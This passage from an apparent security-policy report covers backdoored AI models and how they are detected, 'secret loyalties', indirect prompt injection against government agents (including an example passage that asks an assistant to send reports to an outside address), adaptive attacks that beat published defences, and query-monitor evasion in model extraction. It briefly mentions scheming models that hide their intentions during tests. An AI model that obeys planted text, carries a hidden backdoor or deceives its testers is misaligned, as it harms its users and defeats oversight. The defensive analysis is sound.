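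The results for language models were much worse. On a leaderboard from late 2024, which used a general knowledge test instead of accuracy, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time. A program that returned every model unchanged would still have scored about 0.43, because a clean model counts as fully repaired if its knowledge score doesn't fall, and the leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean.

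Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved scientific problem. They also describe research in which training against adversarial prompts sometimes taught language models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it. A later paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), cites somewhat more encouraging work, in which adversarial training on a model's internal signals, instead of its prompts, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

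### Are large language models a lost cause?

The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. An examiner can't try every possible prompt, and the trigger may be a concept rather than a particular word or phrase. In one experiment the report describes, researchers used the topic of computer science as a trigger.

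This seems to conflict with the perfect scores in the table. Those scores are partly explained by the round having only 12 hidden models, but the kind of backdoor also matters. The Purdue team's method, BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended output and ignores the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the model has learned to continue from each word of that sentence to the next. BAIT therefore adds a possible first word after a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way, with high confidence, after all of them. It repeats this for every word fragment in the vocabulary. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. However, a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

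Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It has the model write text without a prompt and looks for pieces of the trigger in the result. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for insecure code.

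*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a different method, tested the memorisation idea on a harder backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, in this case Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the sampling step and a single backdoor, but the result fits the final report's warning about triggers that are not fixed phrases.

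It may be easier to detect a backdoor when someone triggers it than to find it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a monitor that uses a language model's internal signals to detect when the model is about to misbehave. On models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, the monitor achieved an AUC above 0.99 without having been shown the trigger. But it only gives a warning once someone has used the trigger, which may be too late for a system that acts quickly.

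"Obsolete" therefore seems too strong for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed output in models of up to about 14 billion weights. The report's pessimism still looks justified for triggers based on meaning and for the largest commercial models.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, 10 of which contain a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will find 9 of the 10 backdoored models, but it will also flag about 49 of the 990 clean ones. Only 9 of the roughly 58 alarms will be real, so any one alarm has about a 15% chance of being right.

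In TrojAI's test sets, about half the models had a backdoor. With 500 backdoored models out of 1,000, the same detector would raise 475 alarms, and 450 of them would be real. The AUC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. A detector with an excellent leaderboard score can therefore still give an agency mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare.

The real share of backdoored models may be far below 1%. Reese and colleagues say that scans of models in public repositories with TrojAI's methods have not revealed any coordinated attack on widely used systems. They warn that this does not guarantee safety. The methods could also have missed some backdoors.

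The detector's false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real. Tests on a few clean models can't establish a rate that low. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models has about an even chance of flagging none in a test of 13, so the Microsoft result is compatible with a 5% rate.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In that case, running another detector with the same error rates on the 58 flagged models would leave about 8 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones. In practice, a natural weakness that causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in the other. The agency could screen all its models with quick weight analysis and keep trigger inversion for the suspicious ones, since engineers can test a reconstructed trigger on real images.

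A negative result is also useful. In the example, one of the roughly 940 models that pass the scan has a backdoor, so the risk for each falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That may be low enough for a model that sorts mail, but an opponent targeting a particular military system will have tried to design a backdoor that the scan misses.

### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a model with a "secret loyalty", which would work for an attacker's interests in many kinds of situations without waiting for a signal, so there would be no trigger to find. They rank this as the most sophisticated kind of subversion, above political bias and ordinary backdoors, but say current models are not yet capable enough to scheme for someone this way.

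They expect attackers mainly to poison data, either in the first stage of training or in the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. They list four possible attackers: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents that have become misaligned. In their main scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only when it recognises American software. The bugs are rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, and the company takes nine months to discover the poisoning.

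For auditing, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep provenance records and filter their training data. Auditors would then test the finished model for suspicious outputs and examine its weights for malicious patterns. Because these checks may miss something, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend tight control of the computers used for training, and monitoring that can block harmful actions once the model is in use.

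They ask the US government to help because they think companies have too little commercial reason to develop all this. Intelligence agencies would test developers' security, and NIST would write voluntary standards. A new centre under the Department of Homeland Security would let companies and agencies share information about threats. DARPA, IARPA or similar agencies would start research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models in use.

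Some of the evidence for urgency is weaker than the paper suggests. As an example of attacks on the integrity of AI systems that are already happening, it cites a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on that text, which let users get past its safety limits. This shows that an outsider can get poisoned text into a well-known model, but a phrase that unlocks forbidden answers is very different from an agent that works for a foreign state. The paper also overgeneralizes the finding about 250 poisoned documents by applying it to models of any size, as ExecutiveGov did.

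A more basic objection about secret loyalties is that a model that always favours an attacker gives testers far more chances to notice than one that waits for a rare trigger. Banerjee and Aarne reply that a scheming model could hide its intentions during tests. That is possible, but it requires abilities that they say current models lack, so for now the ordinary backdoor seems the more pressing problem for an agency.

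Their proposals also cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, not the small detectors that armed forces put on drones. An agency that only rents access to a commercial model can't examine its weights, so it would depend on the developer or an outside auditor to do so. They also want private security companies to try to poison frontier models in government-led exercises. This would help to settle how well such audits work, because auditors would have realistic backdoors to look for in models far larger than any that TrojAI could train.

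## How are language models and agents protected from planted instructions?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads. The attack can work even if the model has no backdoor. Developers have made models much more resistant to it, but testers still find attacks that work, so the damage depends largely on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes summaries may mislead its reader. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself, may also delete files or send them to the wrong person.

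### Where government uses language models

The DoD's main platform for language models is GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified system that launched in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that the DoD was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and that 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million staff already used the platform.

In March 2026 the DoD added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build agents without writing code. According to DefenseScoop (2026), these agents can take in data from various sources and carry out multistep tasks, and staff can share them with their teams. Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026). Every data source gives an attacker another place to plant instructions. Sharing also means that people use agents they didn't build, and they may not know which files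 those agents can open.

On 1 May 2026 the DoD announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. One aim, quoted in the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, is to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments".

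A classified network gives some protection because a hijacked agent there would have difficulty sending files to an outsider. But intelligence staff bring foreign documents onto these networks to read them, and the documents can contain planted instructions. These instructions could still make an agent distort a summary, delete records or message the wrong colleague.

Other parts of government seem to be adopting agents more slowly. The America First Policy Institute complains that many US agencies have failed to deploy them because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. It quotes NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as saying that such concerns "hinder adoption today". Civilian agencies would also be exposed to planted instructions, since an assistant that reads benefit applications, for example, takes in text from anyone who applies.

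### Why models follow planted text

Suppose a staff assistant can summarise foreign documents and send messages. An analyst asks it to summarise twenty reports and send the summary to her commander. One report contains a passage, aimed at any AI system that reads it, asking for the other nineteen to go to an outside address. The assistant works roughly like this:

1. Software joins the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the text of the reports into one long sequence of tokens.
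2. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token.
3. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.
4. If the new tokens form a command to the messaging tool, software sends the message.

Nothing in the second step forces the model to treat the analyst's words as instructions and the reports only as data. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and how much they affect the output depends on what the model learned in training. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this lack of separation as the latest form of an old computer security problem. Programmers largely solved it for databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but current language models have no equivalent.

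A rule that a model must ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work. If an analyst asks the model to fill in a form, for example, it has to follow the instructions on the form. The model has to infer from context which instructions the user wants it to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes the wrong inference likely.

### Training against planted instructions

Developers can train a model on documents with planted instructions and reward it for completing the user's task without following those instructions. This is adversarial training applied to text. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections and used its output to train GPT-5.6.

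Test results depend heavily on which attacks the testers try. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters planted text while doing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teams from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using one group of tasks in a simulated office. On other tasks in the same office, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging settings, which the red teams had not used to develop them.

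In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, two of which mainly address jailbreaks, where the user tries to get round a model's restrictions. Their automated attacks tried a piece of text against the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but the new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

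Meta SecAlign, one of the 12 defenses, trains the model to resist planted instructions. Attacks from a fixed test set succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, which became robust only when training kept generating new attacks instead of using a fixed collection. OpenAI's use of an automated attacker is closer to training on newly generated attacks, which may partly explain why its recent models do better.

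This kind of training doesn't slow the finished model down, but it can make it treat harmless text as an attack. For example, the assistant might skip the instructions on the analyst's form or refuse to use a document that mentions AI systems. OpenAI says its training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

### Filters and markers

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks a document before the assistant reads it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the attacks that got through looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents. GenAI.mil's users uploaded more than four million documents in its first months, according to *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce* on the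 news aggregator Particle.news. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of them would have stopped more than 40,000.

Foreign military documents are probably harder to filter for planted instructions than office email, because they are full of real orders and procedures. A filter that flags commands could block the documents an analyst most needs. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worthwhile because they are easy to add and stop some simple attacks.

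Developers can also try to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the text to separate the two, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods leave the model almost as useful and add almost no computing time. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, they kept the attackers' success rate as low as 1%, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers found 265 ways past spotlighting and 178 past sandwiching.

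MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the model twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one but keeps the material the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the material probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. This roughly doubles the computation needed. The adaptive attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% with full knowledge.

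These attackers had plenty of computing power, could try again after each failure, and could see the filters' confidence scores. An opponent may lack these advantages. Someone who plants text in a foreign ministry's files, for example, may never learn whether an American AI agent read it. But an opponent can practise on the commercial versions of the same models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attacks worked across many models and tasks, and that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

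### Limiting what the agent can do

Security agencies put much of their effort into a different kind of protection, which assumes that some planted instructions will get through. On 1 May 2026, the NSA, CISA and their Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts published guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend training and filters too, but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

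The most basic measure is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. If the staff assistant can only read one folder and write drafts, planted text can't make it send anything. The analyst then has to send the summary herself, which takes a few seconds. Such limits are a bigger drawback for an agent meant to work overnight or handle a whole procurement process.

Broad permissions are dangerous because an attacker can use them through the agent. Someone who can't open a file may be able to plant text that makes an agent open it, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. The log will then show a trusted agent taking a permitted action. The agencies therefore want software to check an agent's permissions at every request instead of only at startup, and to issue temporary credentials for sensitive actions. They also want agents to have no write access to their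 own logs.

Developers can split the work between two agents, one that reads untrusted material and has no tools, and one that has tools but never sees the material. Planted instructions may still reach the second agent if the first sends it a free-text summary. A form with fields for date, place and type of unit is safer because software can reject anything that doesn't fit, but it leaves out any information that has no field.

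A stricter defense is to fix the agent's plan in advance. The agencies advise developers to "define explicit control flows", which limit the agent's planning. In the example, the assistant would write its plan before opening any report: read these twenty files, write one summary, send it to the commander. Ordinary software would then carry out those steps and refuse any others, so the planted passage couldn't add a recipient. But the assistant also couldn't react to what it read, so if one report referred to an important annex in another folder, the analyst would have to start a new task to get it.

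A related approach, information-flow control, labels every piece of data and passes the label to anything the agent produces from that data. Software can then block an action, such as a message to an outside address, if untrusted text influenced it. Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, which according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* deterministically prevents indirect prompt injection in agents. Blocking actions this way can interfere with ordinary work, because most of what a document assistant produces comes from documents that nobody has vetted.

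Ordinary code enforces these controls, so an attacker can't get round them with persuasive wording. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked was of this type, so their results are not evidence against it. The controls can still fail if a programmer makes a mistake or an administrator grants too much access. They also don't guarantee that a summary is accurate. The planted passage could cause the assistant to leave out one brigade, and the fixed plan would then deliver the incomplete summary to the right commander.

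As a last check, the agencies want people to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting records or sending data out of the network. They also want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because if the agent decided, planted instructions could get it to skip that step.

Requiring people to approve every agent action would defeat the purpose of having agents. Agents on GenAI.mil averaged about 180,000 sessions a week in April 2026, according to Breaking Defense. One 30-second approval per session would take 1,500 hours of staff time a week, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Reviewers can easily spot a strange address, but to notice a brigade missing from a summary they would have to reread the original reports, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save them.

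Overall, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to expand their access gradually. They don't quantify how much each control reduces an agent's usefulness, but they ask organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The DoD announced its classified-network agreements on the day the guidance came out. The agreements and the guidance don't strictly conflict, because the agreements cover AI in general and a model can answer questions without acting as an agent. But an agent that supported combat decisions on a secret network would be hard to class as low-risk and non-sensitive.

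### Success rates and repeated attempts

A low success rate can be misleading because planting text is cheap and an attacker can do it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of succeeding at least once. After 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

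Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 tasks, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the others. Twenty attempts at each task would then still succeed on only 1% of tasks. If each attempt instead had an independent 1% chance on every task, at least one of the twenty would be expected to succeed on 18% of tasks. Most real cases lie in between, as the table below shows. It combines CAISI's results with figures for newer Claude models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models for several developers.

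| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
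| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The right-hand column is an upper limit for an attacker who keeps repeating the same attack, but an attacker who can see what went wrong and adjust may do better.

How well an agent resists planted instructions also depends heavily on its task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers' success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, and 57.1% even with added safeguards. An agency therefore learns little from a single figure unless the test resembles what its own agent will do.

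Models have improved since then. In the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

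OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its newest flagship model, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. This cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI measured this with automated attacks from GPT-Red and had used the same approach to train the model, so attackers who use other methods may succeed more often.

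The public contest that CAISI analysed is a useful check on such figures, because over 400 people could try any attack they liked. They made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. An agency could therefore reduce its risk considerably just by choosing a model that is hijacked less often.

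The DoD has less freedom to do this. Anthropic's Claude models have the best published results on the Gray Swan test, but the May agreements exclude the company because of a dispute over restrictions on military use (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The military versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok may also behave differently from the commercial models that outsiders have tested.

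At GenAI.mil's scale, even a low attack success rate could produce regular failures. If one in a thousand of the 180,000 weekly agent sessions involved a document with planted instructions, there would be 180 attempts a week. At a 1% success rate, about two would work each week, and at 0.2%, about one every three weeks. Nobody has published the real share of documents with planted instructions, and it may be much lower.

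## How are models and the data inside them kept secret?

An opponent can steal a model's weights, copy its behaviour through model extraction, or work out from its answers what was in its training data. Owners can encrypt the weights, restrict and monitor queries, and train the model in a way that limits what it reveals about individual records. These measures make attacks harder, but a state with captured hardware or hundreds of accounts may still succeed. Leaving secret data out of the model protects it more reliably than any of them.

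*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes how an opponent with a copy of a military model can develop and test evasion attacks offline, without sending the real system any suspicious queries.

Training data can reveal what a government has photographed. The categories a detector is trained to recognize also show what an army is looking for and, if a vehicle type is missing, what the detector can't identify. A language model trained on intelligence reports might even repeat a source's name.

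### Stolen weights and captured hardware

A small drone's detector might take up 50 megabytes, which an intruder could copy in four seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would need almost two days. Limiting outgoing traffic can therefore help protect a very large model, but not a small one.

Encrypting the file protects it if someone steals the disk. But the processor needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so an intruder on the running machine may be able to read them from memory. Trusted hardware is meant to close this gap. In a typical design:

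1. A protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
2. A separate server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
3. If both are correct, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The processor decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the protected part, where even the machine's administrator can't read them.

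Keeping models and their data secret works best in a guarded building. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two companies will run a commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for highly classified work.

How much security a model needs depends on who might attack it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed this question for AI developers in a RAND report on securing model weights. A later RAND report extends their framework to the know-how behind a model and matches five security levels to five grades of attacker. It lists 44 ways to steal this know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across many people and documents.

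A drone over hostile territory has no guards and may have no connection to the server that holds the key. Its crew can load the key before take-off into memory that goes blank when the power fails, but the drone may come down with its power on and the key still in memory. Anti-tamper equipment erases the key when sensors detect someone opening or drilling into the casing. The equipment adds weight and cost, and a hard landing could set it off by mistake. An opponent who captures several drones can also use the first few to practise getting past the equipment.

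Some attacks don't require the key. TPUXtract, a method NC State researchers published in December 2024, recovers a model's hyperparameters (design settings such as the type and size of each layer) from the chip that runs it. An attacker would still need the weights, but knowing the design makes it easier to train a good substitute.

An army can limit what an enemy learns from a captured drone by loading only the categories needed for the mission. Sending new weights to the remaining drones may not stop attacks developed on the captured one, because attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data.

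### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can send it many inputs and train a second model on its answers. Developers call this distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a common and legitimate way to make a smaller, cheaper model when the original model's owner permits it.

Detailed answers make copying easier. Suppose a model's score s is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values plus a constant, and the model reports the confidence

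p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The attacker can recover the score from the confidence, since s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query then gives one equation in 10,001 unknowns, so 10,001 well-chosen queries reveal every weight exactly. If the model reports only "vehicle" or "no vehicle", each query shows only whether s is above or below zero. The attacker then needs many more queries and can never learn the overall scale of the weights, although evasion doesn't require knowing the scale.

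Coarser outputs slow extraction but do not prevent it. They also make the model less useful to analysts, who use confidence scores to decide which detections to check first.

Owners can also limit how many queries each user sends and look for unusual patterns. PRADA, a well-known monitor, checks whether the differences between a client's queries follow a bell curve, as they tend to in ordinary use. Schwarzer and colleagues, from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested PRADA against an attacker using many clients. The attacker had 2,500 queries to use on a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.4% accuracy. PRADA began testing a client only after it had sent 50 queries.

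When the attacker rotated its 2,500 queries among 400 clients, each client sent only six or seven, so PRADA never tested any of them. The researchers then changed PRADA to pool all the clients' queries. Finally, they had the attacker hide its queries in ordinary traffic, which made up 99% of the total. The F1 score in the table combines the other two columns, and the best possible score is 100%.

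| Attack and monitor | Attack queries flagged | Flagged queries that were attacks | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, monitored separately | 46.2% | 100% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, monitored separately | 0% | none | 0% |
| 400 clients, monitored together | 83.1% | 100% | 90.8% |
| 400 clients, monitored together, with ordinary traffic mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The score in the last row is roughly what a monitor would get by flagging every query, since only 1% of the mixed traffic was hostile. The owner would know that something was wrong but not which queries to block. However, the attacker had to send about 250,000 queries instead of 2,500. That might go unnoticed on a busy public service, but it would probably stand out on a closed military network, where the attacker would also have to hijack 400 accounts. The experiment used a very easy task, and Schwarzer and colleagues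 don't report how good the stolen copies were.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, got better results from pooled monitoring by looking at what accounts ask about. Khilar added 50 hostile accounts, each no busier than a typical user, to public logs of ChatGPT conversations. The monitor summarised each account's topics, compared them with the previous month's traffic and looked for groups of accounts that deviated in the same way. In 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used in the design, three versions of the monitor caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

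When ordinary questions made up half of the hostile traffic, one version still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks. It compared only the direction in which each account deviated from normal, not how far, and the added questions don't change the direction. Campaigns that escaped every version improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did, though Khilar measured this on only one model and one maths test.

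These results come from a single independent researcher, and the conditions favoured the defender because hostile accounts made up 14% to 50% of those in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. An attacker who started slowly, while the monitor was still learning what was normal, cut the best version's detection rate from 98% to 32%. The monitor also flagged legitimate testers as copiers, so an army's own evaluators could set it off.

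Some attackers may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary users. Suppose the owner accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, and in 10% of weeks some group of honest users behaves exactly as the attackers would. A monitor that sees only the queries can then catch the attackers at most 10% of the time, because any rule that flags them also flags the honest group. Khilar cites an Anthropic report about a service that forwarded nearly 300,000 real questions from its customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day.

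US agencies say that copying on this scale is already common. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The targets included versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok, the model families that the DoD now uses.

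The agencies recommend that providers share what they see, since each may see only part of a campaign. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also advise stronger identity checks and watching for accounts that run day and night. Providers can give suspected copiers altered answers or quietly move them to a weaker model. This is a poor option for a military service because a commander wrongly suspected of copying would be relying on deliberately worse answers.

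Restricting access can also slow legitimate work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface that lets other software send a model queries automatically. This makes mass copying harder, whether or not the DoD intended this. The same official claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model.

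### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. A training method has this property, with strength ε, if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a spy thinks there is an even chance that a certain photograph was in the training data. Studying the model can multiply the odds that it was by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, or a 73% probability. A spy who started at 1% could reach only 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit for the first spy is 99.97%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection, although real attacks may fall far short of that limit.

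The usual way to train such a model changes each training step:

1. Software computes the gradient separately for each example.
2. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so no example can have a large effect.
3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise and uses the result to adjust the weights.

A program tracks the total ε over all the steps. Most practical versions also allow a very small probability that the guarantee fails. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) responds to the common complaint that nobody knows which ε to choose. It argues that the difficulty is in quantifying privacy itself.

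The protection holds even against someone who has the model's weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes this as a poor fit for language models whose users see only the outputs. It does suit a model on a drone that the enemy may capture.

Armed forces have to define a record carefully. If ten training pictures show the same secret site, the limit for the site is e^(10ε). With ε = 1, a spy who started at even odds could become more than 99.99% certain that the site was in the data. Engineers can treat all ten pictures as one record, but this requires more noise. Differential privacy also doesn't hide a model's blind spots, such as a vehicle type missing from the training data, because these are features of the whole dataset. It doesn't prevent someone from copying what the model can do, either.

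The noise makes models less accurate, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the loss often becomes steep when ε is low. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a language model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles from their titles, and used software to check each claim against the original article.

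| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning with ε = 8 seems to have taught the model nothing about AI topics, most of which were too new for the original model to know about. The differences are small, and the difference between no privacy and ε = 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. But even ε = 8 guarantees very little privacy in the worst case, so a strong guarantee would probably reduce performance more.

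Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models made up claims instead of leaving out what they hadn't learned, and that a fact had to appear several times in the data before a private model learned it. This is a serious problem for intelligence work, where the most valuable fact may appear in a single report. Differential privacy probably suits a vehicle detector better, which needs to learn what thousands of pictures have in common.

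The US Military Academy at West Point and Concurrent Technologies, a contractor, are developing a tool to measure such trade-offs for defence models. ExecutiveBiz reports that their AI Security Assessment Tool will try to steal models, show which designs and training methods leak most, and test how well differential privacy and adversarial training protect them. The team assembled it from code the company wrote for earlier projects. A related project estimates how much of a military classifier's training images an attacker could reconstruct (Concurrent Technologies Corporation, 2025). The announcement of the assessment tool gives no test results.

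### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the DoD was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Language models could already read classified documents to answer questions, but weren't trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the company's model. The DoD would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to try the method on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

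These precautions deal mainly with leaks to outsiders. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned about leaks inside the armed forces. According to *Πεντάγωνο*, myportal.gr's Greek account of the report, he gave the example of a model that reveals an agent's name to military users without the necessary clearance.

A model's weights have no classification markings. Once a model has learned from a thousand reports, nobody can point to the weights that hold one report's contents and block them for certain users. Developers can train the model to refuse some questions, but users may find ways around the refusals. The cautious rule is to let people use the model only if they have clearance for everything it learned from. In an intelligence service that restricts each secret to the few people who need it, this rule could exclude most of the staff or require many separate models.

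By September, officials were using what Vincent calls "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil. That platform is unclassified, so their use there doesn't show that training on classified data has begun.

### Retrieving documents instead

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model use secret documents without learning them:

1. The user logs in and asks a question.
2. Search software looks for relevant passages, but only in documents that this user may open.
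3. It adds the passages to the question and sends both to the model.
4. The model writes an answer, and its weights stay the same.

If an analyst changes jobs, an administrator can withdraw access the same day. Removing a document from the collection also keeps it out of future answers, whereas removing it from a trained model may require retraining. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Brian Raymond, who runs Unstructured, a company in this market, said analysts can retrieve only what their job allows.

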